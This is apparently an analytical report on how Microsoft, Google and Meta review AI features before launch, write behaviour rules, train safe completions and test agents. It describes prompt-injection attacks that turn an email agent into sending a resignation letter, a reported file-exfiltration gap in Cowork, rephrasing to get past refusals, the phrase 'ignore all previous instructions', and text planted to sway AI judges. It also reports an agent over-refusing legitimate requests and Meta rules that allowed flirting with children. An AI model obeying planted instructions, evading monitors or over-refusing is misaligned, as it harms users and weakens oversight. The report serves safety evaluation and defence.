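
Microsoft tested for sensible things, but an outsider can't tell how well Cowork did. Microsoft says the tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" without saying what it was higher than. The application card describes good and bad outcomes for each kind of test but gives no scores or thresholds.

The main safeguard is that Cowork shows the user a preview of a message and waits for approval before sending it. The user can choose not to be asked again about that type of action, but the choice lasts only until the end of the conversation. This limit is a simple way to provide the end date that the email team's STPA table called for on every standing permission.

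The company's two descriptions of this step don't quite match. According to the application card, Cowork pauses before any sensitive action, but according to the transparency report, it doesn't pause if the user already gave permission in the original instructions. Customers deciding whether to let staff use Cowork need to know which is right, because the exception would let Cowork send a message that nobody has previewed.

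Other safeguards limit the damage a mistake can do. Cowork has only the user's permissions, and it can't delete files from the company's cloud storage. It treats outside material with caution and warns the user about suspected prompt injections. It also refuses to rate an employee's performance. Users can pause or cancel a task, and administrators can switch Cowork off for particular groups.

But Cowork can do more than the designers of its safeguards will have tested. Customers can add up to 50 of their own skills (written instructions for particular kinds of work), which Microsoft doesn't validate. Outside companies supply plugins. In the application card, Microsoft tells customers to review the plugins and start with a pilot group, which leaves part of the safety review to them.

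Cowork spent about three months in early access before its general release in June 2026. In May, *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) described a gap in the approval safeguard that could let an attacker obtain a user's files. Early access is meant to reveal such problems. Microsoft's report came out in early September, according to *Microsoft revamps responsible AI rules amid agentic risks* (Mitchell, 2026). The report says the staged release helped the team identify real problems, but its case study of Cowork omits this one. Including it would have given readers a good example and shown them what Microsoft changed before June.

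### Copilot Health

Copilot Health is a part of the Copilot chatbot where users can combine their health questions with medical records and data from devices such as smartwatches. It also went through a Sensitive Use review. The product team worried that answers might be based on unreliable sources, or be unsafe because the user had left out something important.

To address these worries, the Copilot Health team chose sources using published criteria from the US National Academy of Medicine. Copilot Health shows answers written by Harvard Health for more than 500 common conditions and treatments. It also asks follow-up questions to find out what the user has left out, such as how long a symptom has lasted.

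Microsoft tested the product with automated checks that clinicians helped design, with red teaming, and with more than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries. Members of the public also judged how clear, helpful and safe it was. Microsoft doesn't say how many answers the clinicians considered unsafe, or how many it would have considered too many. These numbers matter because people ask Microsoft's consumer products more than 50 million health questions a day. If a chatbot answered all of them and one answer in a million was dangerous, it would give more than 50 dangerous answers a day.

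Microsoft released Copilot Health in stages. The Next Web's *Microsoft launches Copilot Health* (2026) reports that the waitlist opened on 12 March. The preview opened in May to adults in the United States with a Microsoft 365 subscription. Microsoft says thousands of people had helped build and test the product by then. It also says the age and country limits reflect the group in its user research, so the release stayed within the setting its evidence covered, as a good safety case would require. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* presents the phased release as a way to learn from real users while safety evaluation continues.

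Microsoft AI's *Introducing Copilot Health* says that Copilot Health isn't intended to diagnose or treat diseases. But Microsoft's own analysis of Copilot found that nearly one in five health conversations involved people assessing their own symptoms. A disclaimer won't change what those people want to know. The follow-up questions are a better response because they make the product safer for how people will actually use it.

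### Google's launch reviews

Google describes a similar sequence but gives fewer details about its forms and criteria. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says the company writes content and use policies, tests products against them, adds safeguards, and has experts review AI launches before release. A forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves new models. Applications built on those models go through the company's launch software, central expert risk reviews, and forums for particular kinds of application.

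Google gives more detail in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a set of answers to a questionnaire from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Google keeps a list of possible AI risks and uses it to identify which ones matter for a particular launch. The application tests then measure how well the product follows the policies that apply to it. Their results "inform" the launch decision, along with launch requirements and reviews by senior staff. It isn't clear from this whether a bad result stops a launch or is one consideration among several.

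Google also uses red teams to look for problems that its policies don't cover. Its Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, and Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations that year. These counts are weak evidence of which company tests more thoroughly, because an exercise could take an afternoon or a month.

Google has also built a sandbox for testing agents. It imitates websites and known attacks, so an agent can make mistakes there without hurting anyone. Google is adding other agents that check in real time whether the agent being tested follows the rules.

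After the tests, Google usually releases a product first to its own staff, then to trusted outside testers, then to a small share of users. It expands to new countries and languages separately, and requires more tests before it lets anyone under 18 use a product. It also repeats tests after launch and checks whether a problem in one application has appeared in others, which is useful when dozens of products are built on the same model.

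**The agent in Chrome.** Google's browser now has an agent that can carry out tasks on websites. The report describes four safeguards:

- A second AI model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action the agent proposes and vetoes those that don't fit what the user wants.
- Agent Origin Sets restrict the agent to data related to the task. An agent that is booking a train ticket, for example, should have no access to the user's bank.
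- A classifier, a program that sorts content into categories, checks every page the agent sees for hidden instructions.
- The user must confirm sensitive actions, such as making a payment, posting on social media or using a password.

OpenAI's example of an agent sending a resignation letter instead of drafting an out-of-office reply is a good test of this design. The classifier might detect the instructions hidden in the email. If it didn't, the critic should flag the resignation as unrelated to the user's request. Restricting the agent to relevant data would probably not help, because the task requires access to the user's email. Asking the user to confirm would stop the letter only if Google counts sending an email as a sensitive action, and its examples don't include email.

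The outcome of this attack could easily depend on two AI systems, the classifier and the critic, and either can make mistakes. Using both is better than using one if the text that fools the classifier doesn't also fool the critic. Google tests the agent with an automated system that uses language models to generate attacks, starting from examples written by security researchers. But Google doesn't say in its description of the Chrome agent how often those attacks succeed, so readers can't tell from it how safe the agent is.

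### Meta's move to automated review

For years, human reviewers at Meta assessed whether new features for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp could violate users' privacy, harm children or spread misleading content. A feature couldn't reach billions of users until the reviewers approved it. Privacy reviews became mandatory after a 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission, according to current and former employees.

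Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for the broadcaster NPR, in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Internal documents they obtained described the new process. A product team fills in a questionnaire and, in most cases, receives an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision lists the areas of risk and what the team must do about them. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has met these requirements.

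People still review some projects, for example if a project involves new risks or the team wants more advice. But human review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to ask for it.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it was auditing the automated decisions. But the documents showed that it was considering automation in areas such as AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. These areas aren't obviously low-risk, although each presumably includes both serious changes and trivial ones, such as a new colour for the button that reports violent videos.

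In March 2026, Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, gave the company's own account in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta*. Protti describes a risk review programme that covers privacy, safety and security. AI fills in parts of the paperwork, finds the relevant legal requirements, and scans proposals and code for problems. In most cases it does "a first pass", while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new and high-impact cases.

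This sounds more cautious than the process in the 2025 documents, and Meta may have changed that process. But Protti also writes that manual work should be the fallback, not the default. The two statements are compatible if experts check only a sample of the decisions. For a feature outside the sample, the result would be much the same as in 2025.

### For and against automation

The best argument for automation is the number of reviews. Meta conducts tens of thousands a year, and Protti says experts used to spend hours gathering information and completing standard forms before a review could begin. If the AI does the paperwork, the same experts have more time for difficult cases. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told Allyn and Bond that automation could reduce duplicated effort, but that people still need to check it.

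Automation can also make reviews more consistent, because two human reviewers may treat the same feature differently. It can also start earlier. A program can examine code while an engineer is writing it, when changes are easy to make, whereas a human reviewer may see the feature only a week before launch. Protti adds that there are hundreds of data protection laws around the world and that they keep changing. Software is well suited to checking a feature against all of them.

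The critics' main worry is the people who fill in the questionnaire. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts, and that the company doesn't primarily judge them on privacy. It does judge product teams on how quickly they launch. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. A former executive said that faster launches with less opposition mean more risk.

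This objection applies even if the AI is clever. Suppose the email team hasn't thought of scammers. It describes the assistant as a tool for answering mail, and the system returns sensible requirements about privacy and hidden instructions. Those requirements might not include a cap on messages to strangers, because the team's answers give no reason for one. A human reviewer could also miss the scammer, but could ask an awkward question that isn't on the form. A good AI reviewer might do the same if it could question the team and read the design, which is a reason to judge the process by what it catches rather than by whether a person runs it.

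New risks are a harder problem because, under the 2025 process, the product team decides whether its project needs a human review. If the team overlooks a new risk, it may not ask for one. It would be safer to base the decision on facts about the feature. For example, a person could review any feature that can send messages, spend money or talk to children, even if the team thinks a review is unnecessary.

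Consistency also has a drawback. If the automated system can't recognize prompt injection risks, every feature that depends on it suffers, whereas a human reviewer with the same gap affects only the features they review.

Microsoft and Meta both sort cases with a questionnaire. A team answers questions and software sends back requirements, so the companies differ less than the headlines about Meta suggest. The more important difference is in how the cases are checked afterwards. Microsoft says its experts give guidance on the cases and check how the software has sorted them, while in the process Allyn and Bond describe, most teams at Meta confirm their own compliance.

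Meta's audits could settle much of this argument if they were large enough. If the company made 27,000 automated decisions a year and experts found no mistakes in a random sample of 300, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 270 wrong decisions a year. It would make sense to check a far larger share of decisions about children than of decisions about button colours. Meta could also test the system on old proposals for features that later caused harm, to see whether it flags them.

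Protti writes that the programme delivers "dramatically better outcomes" but gives no figures. Neither Meta nor its critics have shown that one kind of review is safer, which would require comparing what people and the AI system each miss. The critics are more convincing on who should decide that a feature needs a closer look, because a team in a hurry shouldn't make that decision.

### How the three procedures compare

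| | Microsoft | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Impact assessment before development; further review before release and at new stages | Tests and expert review before launch; more tests afterwards | AI checks during development; the team confirms compliance before launch |
| Independence | The product team fills in the form; central experts and a red team examine selected cases | Central experts and red teams outside the product team | In 2025, human review only in some cases; in 2026, experts check the AI's first pass |
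| Power to stop a launch | Some uses are off limits; a missed target usually leads to a plan or a central decision | A forum approves models; test results inform decisions about applications | Human reviewers once had to approve launches; now most teams verify their own work |
| Disclosure | Forms, the 2022 rules, review counts and case studies | A description of the process, safeguards and a count of red-team exercises | A general description and a rough number of reviews |

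As written, Microsoft's procedure starts earliest, because the team must identify who could be harmed before it begins development. Meta's automated checks could start just as early and would continue throughout development, but they depend more on the system detecting a problem. Google's documents focus on testing and launch, though the company also says it studies new risks through research.

At all three companies, the reviewers work for the company that wants to launch the product, so they aren't fully independent. Microsoft and Google also bring in outside testers, including government institutes, but mostly for models and severe risks such as weapons. An ordinary feature is more likely to depend on review by employees who are independent of the product team. They can still be effective if they don't report to the person whose launch they might delay.

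The clearest example of a release gate is the one for the agent on Microsoft's website that answers customers' questions about products and licences. The teams behind it run automated tests for safety and for whether answers match their sources, and they halt deployment if the results aren't good enough. Microsoft doesn't publish the pass mark. Its accounts of Cowork and Copilot Health, which could do much more harm, contain no comparable rule for halting deployment.

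Who makes the decision can also depend on where users live. Meta told its staff that decisions about products and data for users in the European Union would stay with its European headquarters in Ireland. The same feature may therefore get closer scrutiny for users in the EU than for users in the United States, which suggests that regulation makes some difference even when it doesn't require approval before launch.

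The companies choose what to publish, and they mostly describe their review activity rather than its results. Microsoft reports how many reviews it did but not how many ended in a refusal, a delay or a major change. Google's description of its launch reviews has no such figures, and neither does Protti's article. Ofcom could find the gaps in companies' risk assessments because it had the power to demand the records. No outsider has examined these companies' feature reviews in that way and published the results.

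Companies could publish more without revealing trade secrets. Microsoft already breaks down the results of the AI security and safety cases it opened after reports in 2025, and says 28% turned out not to be vulnerabilities. It could also break down the results of its 450 Sensitive Use reviews.

A refusal rate would be hard to interpret, because if Microsoft refused none of the 450, its teams might have fixed the problems early or its reviewers might approve everything. It would be more useful to know how often a review changed a feature, and how many of the features that later caused harm had passed review.

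## Writing down what a feature may and may not do

Microsoft, Google and Meta all check features against written rules, so their reviews can only be as good as those rules. "The assistant must respect people's privacy" is a reasonable policy, but it is too vague for a tester to decide whether an answer containing a phone number should pass. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) sets a useful standard: a reader should be able to take a realistic request and write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly allowed or forbidden.

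### One rule in five steps

If the email team gives its assistant web search, the assistant can find out where people live. To turn the privacy policy into a behaviour limit, the team has to name the harm, define what is allowed and forbidden, settle borderline cases with examples, decide how serious each violation would be, and say what the assistant should do instead of complying with a forbidden request.

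The harm in a search for contact details is that someone could use it to track down a person who doesn't want to be found, such as a former partner who has moved away. Naming this harm makes it clear that a home address matters far more than an office number, and that the person at risk is usually not the user, so the user's consent doesn't make the search safe.

For the definitions, the team could borrow from the Model Spec, the public document in which OpenAI (2025) describes how its models should behave. Its privacy rule forbids giving out private or sensitive information about people, even if the information is somewhere online. For public figures, it allows information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. Applied strictly, the first part would cripple an email assistant, because a contact list is full of private phone numbers. The team therefore writes its own version:

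> The assistant may use personal details from the user's contacts, mail and files to write and address the user's messages. It must not search the web for a private person's home address, personal phone number or whereabouts. It must not put one person's details in a message to someone else unless the user asks for that.

The next step is to try the rule on awkward cases. The first four in this table are adapted from the Model Spec, and the last two are the email team's own.

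| Request | Ruling | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| The mayor's phone number | Office number allowed, personal number forbidden | Gives the office number and offers to help the user get in touch officially |
| Contact details for estate agents in one town | Allowed, since they offer a service to the public | Lists them |
| Names and phone numbers from an alumni directory that the user has uploaded | Allowed, since the user already has them | Makes the spreadsheet |
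| Home addresses and card numbers of a company's staff, for a business proposal | Forbidden | Suggests a way to approach the company without private details |
| Flowers for a sick colleague whose address is in a staff list among the user's files | Allowed as the rule stands | Fills in the address |
| "She moved and won't tell me where. Find her" | Forbidden | Declines and suggests no other way to find her |

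The flower example is the most useful. The colleague gave that address to the personnel department, not to the user, and some people on the team will feel the assistant shouldn't use it. If so, they should change the rule now, because otherwise whoever grades the tests will have to decide.

The team could rate the severity of each violation using the scale in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, an OpenAI paper (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). Its four levels (negligible, low, moderate and high) combine how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. Revealing an office number that is already on a company's website would be negligible. Pasting a colleague's mobile number into an email to a supplier might be low or moderate, and telling someone where a former partner now lives would be high. The team could then hold the release if it finds even one high-severity violation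 but tolerate a small rate of low-severity ones.

Security bugs need a different scale, based on what an attacker could do with them. Microsoft (2023) extended its severity ratings for software bugs to cover AI, so that outside researchers and its own engineers could discuss a bug's impact in the same terms. One of the three new categories, inference manipulation, covers attacks that change a model's response to a particular request without changing the model itself. An email with planted instructions would fit this category. Microsoft uses the ratings as guidelines for sorting reports, and also considers how easy the bug is to exploit.

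### Which limits can be changed, and by whom

The Model Spec gives each rule a level of authority, which determines who can override it, so it provides good examples of the different kinds of limit.

| Kind of limit | Example from the Model Spec | Who can change or widen it |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute prohibition | No sexual content involving minors, even when translating the user's own text | Nobody |
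| Content limit with one exception | No private data about people, except to reformat or translate what the user supplied | Nobody |
| Content limit that depends on context | No erotica or extreme gore outside settings such as medicine, history or art | OpenAI |
| Default that needs an explicit request to change | No gratuitous abuse, unless someone asks for a comic "roast" | The business or the user |
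| Default that context can change | No swearing, unless the user wants a realistic pirate | The business or the user, without having to say so |
| Limit on actions | No steps beyond the scope agreed for the task | The business or user who agreed the scope |

In the October 2025 version, sexual content involving minors is the only content in the strictest class. OpenAI keeps the number of fixed rules small because they apply to every business and every user. Defaults can be changed, so a company that builds a maths tutor on the model can tell it to give hints instead of solutions, and a pupil can't cancel that instruction by typing "ignore all previous instructions". The email company could use the same authority to stop users from switching off approval.

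OpenAI wants the assistant and the user to agree on a scope for the assistant's actions, which covers what it may do, what it may spend and when it must stop and ask. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit for finishing the bookings. Every scope must have a time after which the assistant stops, and any other agent it delegates work to must keep to the same scope. The assistant should also prefer actions it can undo. For example, if a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, it offers to archive them instead.

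Action limits are usually easier to enforce and test than content limits. A reviewer can check a log to see whether the assistant spent more than $4,000, but has to judge whether a joke is abusive. Microsoft (2026) has released an open-source standard, the Agent Control Specification, for enforcing action limits in ordinary code. A company can use it to state which tools an agent may use, under what conditions, and which actions need approval.

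Rules are hardest to write for harms that build up over many conversations, such as the emotional entanglement that Microsoft's Sensitive Interactions Policy is meant to prevent. The safeguards Microsoft describes for its consumer products include content classifiers, age-based access and parental controls, and a reviewer can easily check whether a product has them. It is harder to decide whether a chatbot may tell a user "I missed you", and whether it matters if this is the first time or the fiftieth evening in a row.

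In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its rules that discourages language likely to isolate people or make them rely emotionally on the assistant. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17 that December, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a further clarification about relationships with teenagers in August 2026.

OpenAI notes that spam and scams are hard to prevent with rules about what a model writes, because the harm depends on what people do with the text afterwards. It deals with them mainly through usage policies and controls outside the model. The email team's cap on messages to new recipients is also a control outside the model.

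### Judging the answer instead of the request

Companies used to train chatbots mainly to recognise bad requests. The model either complied in full or refused, depending on what the user seemed to want. Yuan and colleagues show that a user could get around a refusal by rephrasing the request. They compare two requests for the same technical figures about igniting firework material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one.

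Their alternative, called safe completion, is to judge the answer. The model helps as much as it can within the rules, which might mean giving a full answer, a general one without the dangerous details, or a refusal with a reason and alternatives. On the firework question, GPT-5 withheld the figures, referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

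When OpenAI changed its training, it also had to rewrite its policy on illegal activity. The policy used to consider whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing, and now considers whether the answer would make wrongdoing materially easier. For example, the model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not a usable guide.

The training begins with example answers, which the model learns to imitate. In the next stage, the model practises on requests and receives a reward for each answer:

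reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose a detailed answer to the firework question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a safe answer with useful alternatives scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training steers the model toward the third answer. A minor violation gets a safety score between 0 and 1, so it lowers the reward less than a serious one does.

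OpenAI compared the two kinds of training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each, graded by an AI system. It tested one pair of models that differed only in their safety training and another pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, that differed in many other respects. In the first pair, safe completion made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear and made little difference otherwise. The model trained with it did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illegal activity, though the paper suggests that these extra failures were mostly minor. GPT-5 Thinking scored higher than o3 on safety, by 9 percentage points on unclear requests and 10 on malicious ones, but some of that may come from its being a better model in general.

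The unsafe answers that remained were also less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were of moderate or high severity, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

In the clean comparison, average helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. This gain should be read with some care, because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score and gives credit for safety advice or alternatives, which the new training teaches the model to offer. The human reviewers' ratings are better evidence, because the reviewers used their own judgement and never saw OpenAI's policy. On 2,000 prompts, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's answer more helpful 30% of the time.

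This approach helps the email team with scammers who make innocent-sounding requests. A plumber or a fraudster could ask for "a polite payment reminder", but the team can check whether the resulting email claims to come from a bank and asks for a password. The request still matters, though. If a user says they want to hurt someone, OpenAI's policy is for the model to refuse even general information it would otherwise provide. Grading answers one at a time can also miss a user who combines several harmless answers into something harmful.

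OpenAI made safe completion the standard style of refusal in the Model Spec in September 2025. Other researchers have been working on more helpful safe answers. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes this as a growing line of research but is more cautious. It keeps the boundary between requests the model refuses and requests it accepts, and tries to make the refusals more constructive.

### Turning rules into tests

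Once the email team has its privacy rule, someone has to write hundreds of test conversations and rewrite them when the rule changes. In June 2026, Microsoft released ASSERT, a free tool that automates much of this work. Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* explains how it works.

The team gives ASSERT a rule in plain language. The tool works out the definitions and edge cases, then drafts a list of permissible and impermissible behaviours for a policy expert to correct. It generates ordinary and hostile test cases across conditions the team chooses, such as the type of user and the tools available. It runs these on the real assistant and records every tool call and reply. Finally, an AI judge compares each record with the rule and gives a verdict, a reason, the part of the rule it relied on, and the step where the assistant went wrong.

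The record of tool calls is important for checking a rule like the one on privacy. The assistant might search the web for a woman's new address, find it, and then decline to reveal it. The reply looks fine, but the assistant has broken the rule against searching.

In Microsoft's demonstration, a travel-planning agent must stay within the user's budget, avoid inventing prices and ignore instructions hidden in search results. It broke this policy in 60% of the five scenarios tested and refused legitimate requests in 40%. Five scenarios are far too few to measure either rate, but the example shows why ASSERT reports the two separately. A team that saw only a combined score might tighten the rules and cause more refusals of legitimate requests.

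Microsoft also compared ASSERT with a simpler in-house method of generating tests, across five kinds of behaviour and three models. ASSERT covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour and found about 1.5 times as many cases worth inspecting. These gains are modest, and Microsoft was testing its own tool. Its main conclusion was that coverage depends largely on how precisely the rule is written, because a vague rule produces vague tests.

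OpenAI has also built tests from the Model Spec to measure how well models follow it (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). OpenAI says its models don't yet follow it fully. Training can lag behind a new rule, and a model can behave correctly in training for the wrong reasons and then fail in a new situation. So a rule in a document or prompt isn't evidence that the feature follows it.

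### When an AI system does the grading

People can't read every answer in a large test, so companies increasingly have AI systems grade them. In Microsoft's checks, which covered more than ten kinds of behaviour, AI judges typically agreed with people 80–90% of the time, while people agreed with each other about 90% of the time.

This level of agreement can still be too low to measure rare violations. Suppose the email assistant breaks the privacy rule in 10 of 1,000 test answers, and the judge is wrong about 15% of answers, whether or not they break the rule. The judge will catch 8 or 9 of the real violations and wrongly flag about 149 good answers, so the measured violation rate will be nearly 16% instead of 1%. If the team then fixes half of the real violations, the measured rate will barely change. Real judges probably make most of their mistakes on borderline cases, so the distortion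 may be smaller on a test with mostly easy cases. Even so, people should check the flagged answers and a sample of the answers that passed before anyone relies on the total.

Microsoft found that some judge models are stricter than others or less likely to treat similar behaviours as distinct. If the team changes its judge between two versions of the assistant, the score can improve even if the assistant hasn't.

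Another danger is that the text under review can influence the judge. OpenAI gives the example of a spam filter reading a comment that advertises a cryptocurrency and includes a note telling language models that it definitely isn't spam. A judge that reads the email assistant's records will see the same planted instructions as the assistant, and could follow them too.

The problem is worse when an AI grader also supplies the reward in training. If the grader tends to rate dangerous answers as safe when they include a disclaimer, the model will learn to add disclaimers, and a similar grader will then pass those answers in the final test. This is a good reason to include human reviewers who haven't seen the policy, as OpenAI did.

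### Meta's approved rules for chats with children

Even if a company checks its AI's answers against its rules without error, the rules themselves can be bad. In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document was more than 200 pages long and defined which chatbot answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products.

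The document gave sample requests with acceptable and unacceptable answers, and sometimes a substitute for what the user wanted. If someone asked for a topless picture of Taylor Swift, for instance, the chatbot could respond with a picture of her holding an enormous fish.

Meta's standards also allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to comment on a child's attractiveness, but prohibited them from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to Reuters, the company's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards.

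A tester could have applied these rules consistently and found no violations in a chatbot that flirted with a 14-year-old. The rules mistakenly drew the line at how explicit the language was. A chatbot can harm a child by acting as a romantic partner even if it never says anything explicit. According to the document, its standards didn't necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers. That may help explain why such examples stayed in, since reviewers looking for the limit of what is tolerable may stop asking whether an answer is good for the child.

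Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, and that such conversations should never have been allowed. The speed of the change suggests that the problem was obvious to people outside the approval process. OpenAI publishes its rules. A company that doesn't want to do that could still show its sample answers to parents and child-protection specialists before approving them. These reviewers would probably learn more from twenty sample answers than from the general policy.

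The day after the report, US Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. Later that month, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies about child safety, and in September the Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta and six other companies to provide information about how their companion chatbots affect young people. Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and discussions of self-harm, suicide and eating disorders. In January 2026, it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version.

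## Studies of how well teams foresee misuse

A review doesn't guarantee that anyone will recognise a harm. Several departments at Meta approved rules that let a chatbot flirt with children. Researchers have tested whether tools and methods make people more likely to recognise harms. In a typical experiment, they describe a product, give people different kinds of help, ask them to list what could go wrong, and compare the lists.

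### Farsight and AHA!

In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested a tool of the same name with 42 people at Google who prototype AI applications by writing prompts, the plain-language instructions for a model. Farsight works inside the program where someone writes a prompt, showing news reports of related AI incidents and using a language model to suggest how people might use the application, whom each use could affect, and how it could hurt them. A simpler version, Farsight Lite, leaves out the interactive diagram in which users explore and edit these suggestions.

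Participants first had ten minutes to list, without help, the harms that a tool for shortening and improving emails could cause. They then examined a toxicity classifier, which flags abusive text, using one of three aids: Farsight, Farsight Lite, or a written guide that combined Microsoft's harm-modelling questions with a list of types of harm. Fourteen people used each aid. Finally, all participants had ten minutes to list the harms an article summariser could cause, again without help.

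People who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.42 more harms in the last task than in the first, and those who had used Farsight Lite listed 3.00 more. People who had used the guide listed 0.14 fewer. Wang and colleagues suspect that the guide had tired three of its users, so fatigue may explain some of the gap.

Seven raters scored all 989 harms in the study, and they judged the harms people listed after using Farsight to be no more likely or severe than those listed before. But the raters barely agreed. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For example, one participant wrote that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation, and three raters scored the likelihood of this as 1, 3 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 4. With ratings this noisy, the study could easily have missed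 a real change in quality.

At first, most participants thought about harm by starting from ways the model could fail, much as in an FMEA. Afterwards, more of them started from who would use the feature and for what. Both versions of Farsight prompted people to consider misuse more than the guide did. In another task, Farsight suggested that scammers might use a maths tutor to explain investment schemes to their victims. Some participants found this useful and others found it far-fetched. The email team could expect the same disagreement about many of its own misuse cases.

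Participants did the last task right after using the tool, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit lasts until someone's next project.

Farsight built on *AHA!*, an earlier tool from Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023). AHA! pairs each kind of person a system could affect with each kind of error it could make, and writes the start of a short story about each pair. In one, the reader is a qualified job applicant whom a hiring system has rejected. Online workers and a language model, GPT-3, then describe the harm that follows.

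AHA!, a tool that collects examples of harm from people and GPT-3, produced 4,113 examples for five imaginary systems, including ones for hiring, loans and diagnosis. The 98 workers and GPT-3 gave different kinds of harm, so their combined list was more varied than either list alone. Nine responsible AI professionals who read the results said they found harms they wouldn't have thought of. They also warned that the tool replaces the work of thinking up harms with the work of reviewing them. At one minute per harm, a team would need almost 14 hours to review the average list for one system.

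### AI assistance since 2025

These early tools used language models that are now long out of date. Two later experiments used a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which is also well behind the best models of December 2026.

*Privy* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied 24 people who develop consumer AI products and aren't privacy experts. Each participant had 40 minutes to pick the three most important privacy risks of an imaginary product and propose remedies. The product was either a tool that summarises online meetings or a social media feature that chooses the audience for a post. Half the participants got suggestions from GPT-4.1, and the other half followed the same steps in a document with fixed questions. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the results on a six-point scale without knowing who had used the AI.

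The experts rated the AI-assisted work higher on every measure. Its risks averaged 5.09 for relevance and 5.46 for severity, compared with 4.06 and 4.49 for the other group. Its remedies averaged 4.37 for how well they dealt with the risks, compared with 3.35. Participants could copy the AI's suggestions, so the experts were partly rating GPT-4.1's work. This may not matter to a company that only wants a good assessment, but it matters more if the company also wants its engineers to learn to notice risks.

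The two groups found their versions about equally useful, so a survey of users would not have shown the difference the experts saw. Participants were also too confident in their remedies. They considered them effective for 56 of the 72 risks they had named, but the experts' average rating was 3.86, just below "slightly agree". This is a good reason to have people outside a team judge its safeguards too.

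Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, tested teams instead of individuals. In ten workshops, 54 people assessed either a chatbot companion that gives emotional support or a system that helps allocate kidneys for transplants. Half the teams had an AI tool that gave hints when asked, grouped similar ideas and found related incidents. People who work in law or AI engineering then rated the ideas.

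| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Plausibility of the risks (1–5) | 3.86 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Severity of the risks (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.30 | 3.51 | 3.53 |
| Participants' confidence in assessing risk (1–5) | 3.80 | 3.03 | 1.77 | 2.00 |

The AI improved all the ratings in the table for the chatbot but made no significant difference to those for the kidney system. Govers and colleagues suggest that current AI may be of limited help with tasks that need deep expertise. That is plausible, but the raters weren't transplant specialists and might not have recognised an expert's insight. The study also compared only three teams with three others for the chatbot and two with two for the kidney system, so one unusually talkative team could have changed the counts considerably.

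The AI mostly suggested risks related to the model's capabilities, while people thought more about social and long-term risks. A team that relied on the AI could therefore give too little attention to slow harms such as emotional dependency.

Participants who had the AI's help were also more comfortable recommending the chatbot to a friend (2.74 out of 5, compared with 1.97), even though their teams had listed more risks. Their greater comfort may be reasonable if the teams had also found good remedies, but it was premature because the chatbot was imaginary and nobody had built the remedies.

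In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had some participants read AI-generated stories about users before listing harms. These participants' answers were spread fairly evenly over 17 types of harm, while 79.1% of the answers from people who hadn't read stories were about privacy and well-being. A wider spread is useful early in a review, when the team can still discard bad ideas easily. It isn't always better, because privacy may be the main problem with a health app.

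Most of these experiments relied on volunteers. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) points out that people who already care about responsible AI are more likely to volunteer, and earlier studies didn't control for this. An email team that has to use such a tool a week before launch may get much less out of it than the volunteers did.

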